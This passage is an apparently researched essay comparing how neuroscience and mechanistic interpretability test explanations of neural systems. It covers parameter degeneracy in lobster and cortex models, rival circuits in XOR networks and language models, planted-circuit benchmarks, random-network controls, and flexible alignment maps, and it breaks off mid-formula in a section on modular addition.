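| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker's burst | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features of the rhythm within the range found in 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features within 10% of one chosen fast, medium or slow circuit | 534, 633 and 207 | less than 0.01% each |

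The stricter requirements excluded most circuits, but the remaining ones still differed greatly. All 150 combinations of the three cells could produce a rhythm within the lobsters' range. Even in the three groups with nearly identical rhythms, most synapse strengths varied from zero to the maximum.

The rhythm did constrain some properties of the circuit. Only 0.1% of the circuits that matched the lobsters had a synapse from LP to PY stronger than 3 nanosiemens, and experiments had found this synapse to be weak in the real animal. The rhythm's speed also narrowed down the possible pacemakers. The same measurements can therefore be strong evidence about one parameter and almost no evidence about another.

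Later models of this kind of circuit can also produce similar results with different settings. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, the circuits in one collection had very similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a way to estimate the whole range of compatible settings for 31 parameters of the crab's circuit, instead of testing a fixed grid.

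The simulations alone show that lobster circuits could vary this much and still produce the same rhythm, not that real ones do. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how animals build their circuits. Prinz and colleagues do have some direct evidence of variation, because experiments had found severalfold differences between animals in individual membrane currents of the same identified neuron.

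Prinz and colleagues suggested a harder test, which would require a model to work under several neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave. The real circuit produces different rhythms under different neuromodulators. In later simulations with dopamine or another drug, however, the circuits that passed still differed widely in some parameters.

### Realistic activity with different wiring

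A much larger model has a similar problem. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 67,000 point neurons and about 24 million connections. Rimehaug and colleagues had tuned their model of the same area by trial and error. Ito and colleagues' simulator instead estimates how a small change in each synaptic weight would affect the fit, so a program can adjust all the weights together. Training takes about six and a half hours on one graphics processor.

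The program adjusted the weights until the simulated neurons resembled recorded ones in their firing rates, their synchrony and the strength of their preferences for particular orientations and directions of movement. It also penalized any departure of the spread of synaptic weights from the spread measured between pairs of real cells. Ito and colleagues then trained ten more networks without this penalty.

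The activity of these networks was about as realistic. For peak firing rates, the median similarity to the recordings was 0.70 with the penalty and 0.73 without it. For orientation preference, it was 0.64 and 0.68. Activity alone would have given a modeller no reason to prefer the biologically limited version.

The wiring was different, though. With the penalty, excitatory connections were generally stronger between neurons that responded to similar images. Without it, strong connections developed both between neurons with very similar responses and between neurons with opposite responses. Among the excitatory cells of layer 2/3, connections favoured cells that preferred the same direction of movement when the penalty was applied, but cells that preferred different orientations when it was not.

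Electron microscopy gives some independent support for the version with the penalty. It shows larger contacts between excitatory cells with similar preferences, both overall and in two pathways. Larger contacts usually mean stronger synapses. However, within layer 2/3 the effect is weak even in the version with the penalty, so anatomy so far provides little evidence about the most striking change.

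Realistic firing did not determine the synaptic weights in Ito and colleagues' model, even though firing rates in Rimehaug and colleagues' model depended mainly on synaptic weights. Direct measurements of synapses, rather than additional recordings of activity, narrowed the possibilities. This somewhat weakens the case for testing models mainly against more kinds of activity signal, though Ito and colleagues did not compare the two versions on a field such as the LFP.

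### Counting every explanation of a small network

An artificial network can be small enough that researchers can check every possible explanation. The main example in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, between the inputs and a single output. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

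The researchers began one search with circuits. They listed the possible sub-networks, deleted everything outside each one, and ran it on the XOR inputs. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning those with a circuit error of zero. For each one, they went through the layers and looked for the logic gates each neuron could be computing. They accepted a gate if a threshold on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

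A neuron from a second XOR network in the paper helps explain these numbers. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when the inputs differ. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is between the two lower levels, but it has already computed XOR if the threshold is between the two upper levels. Both readings pass the test, even though they imply different algorithms.

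Other interpretations differ much less. In the same example, the neuron receives input from one neuron that computes "not both" and another that computes "neither". It could be combining them with OR or copying the first. These two operations give different results only if "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which never happens on a real input. The count includes both interpretations, so it exaggerates the number of substantially different algorithms. A researcher could distinguish them by forcing the two earlier neurons into that combination.

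The other search began with two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates. The researchers looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They accepted an alignment map only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 1, meaning that every swap of internal values had the same effect in the network and the algorithm. After they left out maps that a larger perfect map already covered, 159 perfect minimal maps remained, with at least one for each algorithm.

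The swaps did exclude many algorithms. For the second network, the researchers tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain complexity, and only four had a perfect map. But such tests have a limited ability to distinguish between algorithms for XOR, because it has four possible inputs. This allows only 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable, and each swap can only give a 0 or a 1.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. The counts from the circuit search are underestimates, because it covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

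Giving a network more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, and changes beyond that were not significant. A likely reason is that a network with several tasks has less spare capacity. This gives some hope that language models have fewer explanations per task, since they do far more than compute four gates, but they also have far more neurons.

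The researchers checked several other possible causes. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted but did not remove the problem. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

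### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't list all the circuits in a language model, but they can search for a few that differ as much as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on a popular test of name prediction. In this test, the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

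Both circuits chose the right name every time, even with the rest of the network set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. That is close to the overlap expected by chance. After 20 such searches, the circuits together used 7,382 connections, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that there is no common core, but their results seem more mixed to me. Eleven shared connections were enough for over 90% accuracy on their own, and just three connections reached 86.7%. Removing any one of these three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Deleting all three from the circuits already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search that excluded them found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues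 could find good circuits without the three only after splitting the task into two versions by the order of the names.

The choice of test also affected how similar the circuits were. In a separate experiment with another search method, Chen and colleagues compared two targets. The two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, compared with 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. This is good evidence that a more detailed observable rules out more circuits, although even the stricter target allowed substantially different ones.

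In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits with different connections also work differently. They tested five small open language models from the Pythia family on copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The rule was always the same, but some sequences used rare words and others used common ones. An automatic search produced 75 circuits.

Repeated searches gave different circuits even for words of similar frequency, so the differences between circuits for rare and common words did not show that the models had separate circuits for each. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from words of similar frequency shared 38.5% of their connections on average, compared with 36.6% for pairs from words of different frequency. When Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one frequency group to the core common to all groups, accuracy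 on the other groups improved 81–97% as much as accuracy on the group the connections came from. In the four larger models, the connections that most groups shared accounted for at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

So the differences came mostly from the search. It removes connections one at a time, and when several could play the same small part, a slight change in the inputs can determine which one stays. We still learn something about the network from the fact that these connections can replace each other, but not from which one the search happens to keep.

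Circuits with different connections are not always interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one variant of a task can do poorly on another variant, which suggests that a model may use several mechanisms for what researchers regard as one task. The rival circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable either. Researchers therefore need to run each circuit on inputs where the others work, as well as compare the circuits' connections.

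### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested alternative circuits within small groups of neurons. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so a computer can test them all. The study is small, with at most 11 usable questions per model in its main task and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters.

In one experiment, a model had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to zero. This reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and new ones. By the usual standards, they looked like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

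Yavuz then replaced their activations with values from questions about other capitals, and the margin changed by about 1% or less. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question. Zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the model depends on, but there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular capital. A control with random neurons could not have shown this.

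The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made three models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, on 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

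The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. Among the questions where the full group worked, 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 had two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer. Yavuz determined this from the scores and did not check what text the models would then generate.

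These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose the margin is 3 and each of four neurons lowers it by 2. Any two of them are enough to change the answer, so two non-overlapping pairs can each do it, even though all four neurons contribute to the same sum. With a margin of 7, all four would be necessary. The measured effects did roughly add up in this way, and non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident, occurring in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

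### Does an explanation have to be unique?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a system, even when other explanations work too. Someone who wants to change "Scar" to "Simba" needs only one set of neurons that works, whether or not another set would also work. Physicists also use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

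A dispute about alignment maps was partly about this. Critics of one method for finding such maps objected that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, so the explanation might misrepresent how the network works. Defenders replied, in part, that the method's explanations still predicted and controlled the network's behaviour. Both could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

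The pragmatic reply is convincing as long as the rival mechanisms agree wherever anyone will use them, but mechanisms that agree in training may not agree elsewhere. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical settings can learn qualitatively different solutions to the same task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if its activity was too easy to predict from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the tasks in unusual ways, and some did better in difficult conditions that they had not been trained on. If a researcher picks the wrong mechanism as an explanation, it may predict familiar behaviour perfectly and fail in a new situation, which matters a great deal when judging whether an AI system will be safe in new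 conditions.

Choosing the simplest explanation is not a reliable solution. The XOR researchers point out that it would be odd to reject a completely different account of a network because it needs one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or judging it by several complementary criteria. Using several criteria is close to what Einevoll and colleagues want for brain models, but the XOR study did not test whether this would reduce the number of explanations.

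### When redundancy is real

Sometimes a network has several ways to do the same thing. Earlier researchers found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 that are largely inactive until someone ablates the main heads for choosing a name, and then take over much of their work. An explanation that lists only the main heads is incomplete, and a test that accepts either set as capable of choosing the name has not failed.

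If two explanations predict different results for an experiment that researchers could do but haven't done, the test has failed to separate them. The XOR neuron that might be using OR or copying its input is a simple example. If researchers do such experiments and both explanations still hold, redundancy becomes more plausible. They can then ablate each supposed pathway alone, followed by both together. If the network still works after losing either pathway but fails after losing both, the pathways probably back each other up. It also helps to check that both are active in the intact network, because a search can assemble a sub-network that works in isolation but that the network does not normally use.

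Finding no difference is informative only if the method could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to follow two rules. Depending on a cue, a network had to either copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The procedure that had found no functional difference between rare and common words detected the difference between these two rules.

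## Tests on systems whose mechanism is already known

Makou and colleagues had some reason to trust their procedure because it worked on small networks whose two rules they had chosen themselves. Researchers in both fields test methods this way: they take a system whose mechanism they know, give the method the kind of data it would normally get, and compare the result with the known mechanism. The mechanism may be known because engineers designed it, a modeller wrote its equations, or a researcher built it into an artificial network. Some researchers instead use an untrained network, which has learned nothing, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in it must be wrong.

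### A video-game chip treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulator could compute the state of every transistor at every moment. The results could be checked against the textbook account of such chips, in which the processor fetches an instruction, a decoder translates it, and the decoded signals control registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic. The chip's three "behaviours" were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

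Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. About 1,560 transistors made no difference, and another 1,560 were necessary for all three games. The other 186 were necessary for only one game, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the games differ in which of these they need at the start. Someone who saw only these counts could wrongly conclude that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

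They also treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a visual neuron's firing might, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness.

To imitate the local field potential (LFP), they added up the switching in a region of the chip and smoothed the total over time. The resulting signals had different rhythms in different regions and looked much like brain recordings. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip. The signals left out currents and the material around them, so they were not LFPs in the physical sense. They were also calculated from the switching record, so they contained no information beyond it.

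Granger causality did somewhat better. This method infers that one signal influences another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second. It correctly found from the LFP-like signals that the decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two independent parts of the decoder. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

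The analyses found real parts of the mechanism but not the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording compared these results with what an engineer would call understanding, but did not score them numerically. They also acknowledged that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game.

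The study is weaker evidence about the proposal to test brain models against several signals. Jonas and Kording looked for a mechanism in the data, whereas Einevoll and colleagues want modellers to propose a complete mechanism and calculate what it predicts. Nobody built a rival model of the chip to see whether the LFP-like signal could rule it out.

### Recovering the settings of simulated brain tissue

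Dynamic causal modelling tackles the inverse problem by fitting a small model of brain tissue to an LFP or EEG and taking the fitted parameters as estimates of properties such as synaptic strength. Thomas (2023), in *Evaluation of dynamic causal modelling and Bayesian model selection*, tested one version on simulated spiking neurons. Earlier tests had mostly generated their data with the same equations the method assumes, which probably made the method look better than it is.

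The version Thomas tested assumes a Jansen-Rit model, which describes a piece of cortex by the average voltages and firing rates of three populations of neurons. It also assumes that firing rates rise in proportion to voltage, without levelling off. The predicted signal at each frequency *f* is then a simple product:

|*Y*(*f*)| = |*H*(*f*)| × |*U*(*f*)|

*U* is the input, *Y* is the signal, and *H* describes how strongly the tissue passes on each frequency. The parameters determine *H*, so the method searches for the parameter values that best reproduce the recorded spectrum.

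The true system was a network of 750 pyramidal and 750 inhibitory neurons with known parameters. Thomas supplied the average voltage of the pyramidal cells as a stand-in for the LFP. The task was easier than any real one, because the method was given the correct wiring plan and the correct value of every parameter except the one it was estimating. Even so, its estimates followed the true values well for only two of six parameters.

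| Parameter | Rank correlation between estimate and truth |
|---|---|
| Size of the response to an excitatory input | 0.93 |
| Strength of connections from pyramidal to inhibitory cells | 0.86 |
| Strength of connections from inhibitory to pyramidal cells | 0.43 |
| Speed of the response to an inhibitory input | 0.39 |
| Size of the response to an inhibitory input | −0.18 |
| Speed of the response to an excitatory input | −0.32 |

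A high rank correlation means only that the estimates are in the right order. In one example, the true strength of the connections onto inhibitory cells was 75 and the estimate was 91.

Thomas also tested whether Bayesian model selection, which compares how well rival models explain the data, could identify which parameter had changed. A researcher might want to do this after giving someone a drug. The right answer was always among the most likely ones when the data came from the simplified equations, but the method never identified it when the data came from the spiking network.

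A simpler experiment suggests why. In a group of 100 unconnected neurons that never fired, the method recovered both parameters accurately. When Thomas let the neurons fire and reset their voltage after each spike, the errors grew with the firing rate. The spikes had changed the spectrum, and the equations did not include this effect.

Thomas assumed no prior knowledge of the parameters and noted that realistic assumptions about them would probably have improved the estimates. The results also apply to only one form of dynamic causal modelling. But the simulated network was deliberately similar to the model the method is based on, so the parameters of real tissue could easily be harder to estimate.

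A newer approach trains a neural network on many simulations to estimate parameters directly from a signal. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tried this with another Jansen-Rit model. The true values of four parameters were known: connection strength, the amount of input, the speed of synaptic responses and the strength of inhibition. The team used a realistic head model to calculate the EEG at five electrodes, added noise and summarised each recording with seven features, such as total power and dominant frequency.

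They scored the estimates with

*R*² = 1 − Σ(θ − θ̂)² / Σ(θ − θ̄)²

where θ is a parameter's true value, θ̂ the estimate and θ̄ the average true value. A perfect method scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The mean *R*² was 0.79. The method recovered the strength of inhibition best (0.92) and the amount of input worst (0.70).

The team then removed one feature at a time and retrained the network. Removing total power lowered the mean *R*² by 0.21, to about 0.58. Removing any other feature lowered it by no more than about 0.04, and removing the slope of the spectrum made no significant difference. The other features may still be informative, because when two features carry the same information, the network can use one in place of the other.

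Deshmukh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a method that takes less computation could identify the important features. They added gates, which multiply each feature by a weight that the network learns, and used the weighted size of each feature to measure its importance. Total power ranked last or second to last on this measure. Across all seven features, the measure correlated negatively with the losses from retraining, at about −0.6, even though the gates hardly affected accuracy. A researcher who trusted the gates might therefore have discarded total power, although it did help to recover the parameters.

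The good recovery should be treated with the same caution that Thomas applied to earlier tests. The training and test data came from the same equations, which contain no individual spikes. The five electrodes also recorded the same source at different strengths, so they did not provide five independent kinds of evidence.

When experimenters deliberately change something in a living brain, they know part of the mechanism behind the signals they record. Martínez-Cañada, Noei and Panzeri (2021), in *Methods for inferring neural circuit interactions and neuromodulation*, review a spiking model in which more excitation, relative to inhibition, flattens the spectrum of the local field potential (LFP). The spectrum did become flatter when experimenters made pyramidal cells in mice more excitable. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that the cause can be inferred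 from the spectrum. The review proposes, as future work, testing that by checking whether an inference method can identify which manipulation each animal received.

### Circuits planted in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers can build a network with a mechanism they have chosen. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An early layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. After "x b x", the output is 2/3. The researcher knows which component does each step and can check whether a circuit-finding method identifies those components.

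Compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, since each variable gets its own place in the network. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, uses training to produce less artificial weights. Its developers trained the networks so that swapping internal values had the effect that a chosen algorithm predicts, and so that components outside the planted circuit had no effect on the output. The collection includes networks based on Tracr programs and one that chooses names, as in the earlier Mary and John example.

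This training makes the circuit's location known, but it may also favour methods like activation patching, because the output changes only when a researcher replaces the activations of the planted components. Networks trained without this constraint are not pushed to keep their other components inactive.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 compares methods on four tasks, using four ordinary language models and one model from InterpBench with a planted circuit. One part tests how well methods find the important components and connections, and the other tests how well they find where a model represents a particular variable. Only the planted circuit can be compared directly with the circuit a method finds. Nobody knows the complete circuits of the ordinary models, so the benchmark scores circuits found in them by how well they preserve the model's behaviour.

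In the benchmark's first results, the best circuit-finding methods either estimated the effect of patching each connection or learned which connections to keep. For locating variables, the best method fitted a linear alignment map to examples of the right answers, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. In a competition based on the benchmark later that year, one team improved the results for locating variables by using non-linear maps, among other changes. But experiments on untrained networks show that a better score from a more flexible map may not mean a better explanation.

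### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A common analysis found brain activity related to the photographs because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. With a threshold of 5%, about 50 of every 1,000 inactive locations will seem active by chance.

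*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to interpretability methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. In one demonstration, the researchers gave sentences from film reviews to an untrained language model. Some patterns in its activations had a nominally significant correlation with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, could also predict a review's sentiment better than chance, even though the model had never learned anything about reviews.

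The paper recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on randomised versions of it. In a simple test of this kind, a researcher analyses *n* random networks and counts the number *k* that score at least as well as the trained one. The result is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If none of 99 random networks does as well, *p* is 0.01. In the paper, comparing probe results with those from random networks removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, for instance to check whether the information was already present in its representation of the input words.

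A control using networks with random weights has exposed a weakness in common scores for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. Another language model labelled a sample of the features, then used the labels to judge which words should activate each feature. In the largest model, the labels worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. The reconstruction scores were often similar too. In the smallest models, the label scores differed more clearly between trained and random networks.

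The labels for random networks can be correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Paris" and is correctly labelled "Paris". But the correct label doesn't show that the network has learned anything about Paris.

Another measurement did reveal a difference. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

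entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token *i*. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, but it showed a difference here that the usual scores had often missed.

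### How an alignment map can supply the answer

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied a similar control to interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher uses an alignment map, φ, to transform the network's activations *h* into φ(*h*), then replaces the part that stands for a variable with the same part from another input. The researcher transforms the result back with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network from the changed activations.

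Earlier studies had mostly used linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend or fold the space they occupy. Sutter and colleagues also tried neural networks as maps. One of their tasks was to predict the name that completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the first or the second person is giving, then chooses the other person. Replacing this variable with its value from a sentence in which the first person gives should change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

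The experiment used Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. None of the models could do the task before training, and the two smaller ones still couldn't after full training. Yet with a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree) reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The map had been trained on a million interventions and had in effect learned the task in place of the model.

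Results during training support this interpretation. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores from the beginning. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, a flexible map also scored over 80% before training, on a task with two possible answers.

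The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. This is mainly because different inputs produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input and assigns the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it chooses activations that lead to the required answer. The proof assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover the untrained language models, for which the evidence comes from the experiments.

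A map may exist in theory but be impossible to learn in practice. One algorithm for comparing pairs copies the first input and then calculates the answer in a single step. Even the flexible map scored only about 50% with this algorithm. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on the same 1,000 examples, it memorised them and scored above 99%.

Another check in the paper makes the results for language models less alarming. The test sentences in the main experiment were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with entirely new names, the flexible map failed on the untrained version. On the trained version, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the linear map did fairly well. Holding back a whole category of inputs therefore revealed the false match in the untrained model without ruling out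 flexible maps altogether.

Researchers could instead allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers had found some in smaller networks. This makes the restriction more reasonable for language models, but researchers may have found no examples partly because they used linear methods to look for them. Sutter and colleagues favour deciding case by case and weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

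*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) raises a related problem. Exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a further condition that assigns each one a separate part of the network. A perfect score can therefore support a claim about how the whole system behaves without supporting one about a particular component.

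### Which tests show that another observable helps?

Most of these tests show only that a method can give misleading results. Jonas and Kording calculated several kinds of signal from the chip but did not test whether combining them explained it better than using one. In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues show that one score can be high even when the explanation is wrong. Planted-circuit benchmarks usually compare different methods, rather than the same method with more or fewer kinds of measurement.

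The EEG study is the clearest exception. Deshmukh and colleagues knew the true parameters, changed only the available features and found that total power greatly improved the estimates. Thomas's tests on the simplified equations include a smaller example. When connections were weak, the method could recover the size of the excitatory response only if it was given the input's firing rate, because strong input to weak synapses produces the same signal as weak input to strong ones.

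In both cases, the additional quantity helped because it distinguished settings that otherwise looked alike. The chip's LFP-like signal did not help Jonas and Kording understand the chip in this way, even though it looked more like a brain recording. Both positive examples also concern parameter values in a model whose structure was already correct. Thomas's results for model selection suggest that choosing between different mechanisms is harder.

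The nearest example in interpretability is token entropy, which separated trained from random networks when other scores often did not. But recognising that a network has learned something is much easier than finding out how it works. None of the studies above ran a direct test, which would start with a planted circuit and a set of wrong explanations that all reproduce its outputs. Researchers could then count how many of the wrong explanations also predict the internal activations, and check that the true explanation does too.

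### Do planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

A test on a simple planted mechanism gives stronger evidence when a method fails than when it succeeds. There is little reason to trust a method on a large language model if it cannot find a circuit that researchers have deliberately isolated. But a method that finds the circuit may have relied on that isolation. Learned networks often contain redundant parts, such as the backup attention heads in GPT-2, and use the same units for several purposes. In InterpBench, a planted circuit cannot have backups elsewhere in the network, because training removed the influence of everything outside the circuit.

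A failure is weaker evidence against a method if the test system breaks an assumption that would hold in the real one. This objection may apply to the microprocessor study, because the chip has far fewer connections per component than a brain, and engineers designed it instead of letting it learn. Jonas and Kording reply that the chip should in many ways be easier to understand, since it is smaller, has only one type of transistor and contains no randomness. Their reply is a good reason to worry about the methods, but it does not show that every method would fail on a brain for the same reason.

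Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience methods on trained artificial networks instead. Their units combine many inputs, roughly as neurons do, and researchers can observe and change every part of the network. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how such a network works. Researchers who choose the mechanism beforehand tend to pick a simple one of a kind they already expect, and knowing it can influence how they interpret the results.

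When the mechanism isn't known, researchers have to test a method by its predictions. Lindsay proposes using the method to form a hypothesis about the network, then running new interventions that could prove the hypothesis wrong. This avoids the artificial simplicity of planted circuits, but it brings back the problem of degeneracy, because several hypotheses may predict the same results. A method that passed both kinds of test would have much better support than one that passed either alone, because planted mechanisms can reveal when it has chosen the wrong hypothesis, and trained networks can reveal whether it works on mechanisms that nobody designed.

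## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

In the tests on simulated brain tissue, an extra measurement improved the estimates when its value differed between parameter settings that otherwise looked alike. The same reasoning should apply to artificial networks, because it doesn't depend on whether the system consists of cells or numbers. It is less clear whether the rest of the neuroscience test carries over, because researchers can already read an artificial network completely and usually fit the map that connects the network to an explanation.

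### Why a second observable can help

Suppose a system multiplies its input *x* by an unknown number *a*, and then by another unknown number *b*. If an input of 1 gives an output of 6, *a* and *b* could be 2 and 3, or 12 and 0.5. Trying more inputs doesn't help, because each one reveals only the product *ab*. Recording the middle value, *ax*, reveals *a*, and therefore *b*.

Mathematicians call *a* and *b* structurally non-identifiable when only the output is available. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) explains that more data of the same kind can't solve this problem, even if the data contain no noise, but an additional measurement sometimes can. A parameter is practically non-identifiable when the data are merely too few or too noisy, in which case more of the same data may be enough. Testing a circuit on another million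 similar prompts therefore helps only with the practical problem.

In the model of mouse visual cortex, the current source density (CSD) was a useful additional measurement because moving the synapses changed it but often had little effect on the firing rates.

Another example is a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring came from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. According to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, the model with the correct wiring but random values for the unmeasured properties of cells and synapses predicted well whether cells prefer light or dark, but predicted poorly which direction of motion they prefer. The researchers got good predictions of both only when they also trained the model on a visual task. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work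 that found that one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a few neurons can identify which one occurs.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The nearest equivalent in interpretability is work on small networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms for this task. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm uses multiplication to add the two angles. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points to get the midpoint of the straight line between them, then doubles that midpoint's angle.

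*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the formula for the score that the Pizza algorithm assigns to each possible answer *c*:

Pizza score = |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

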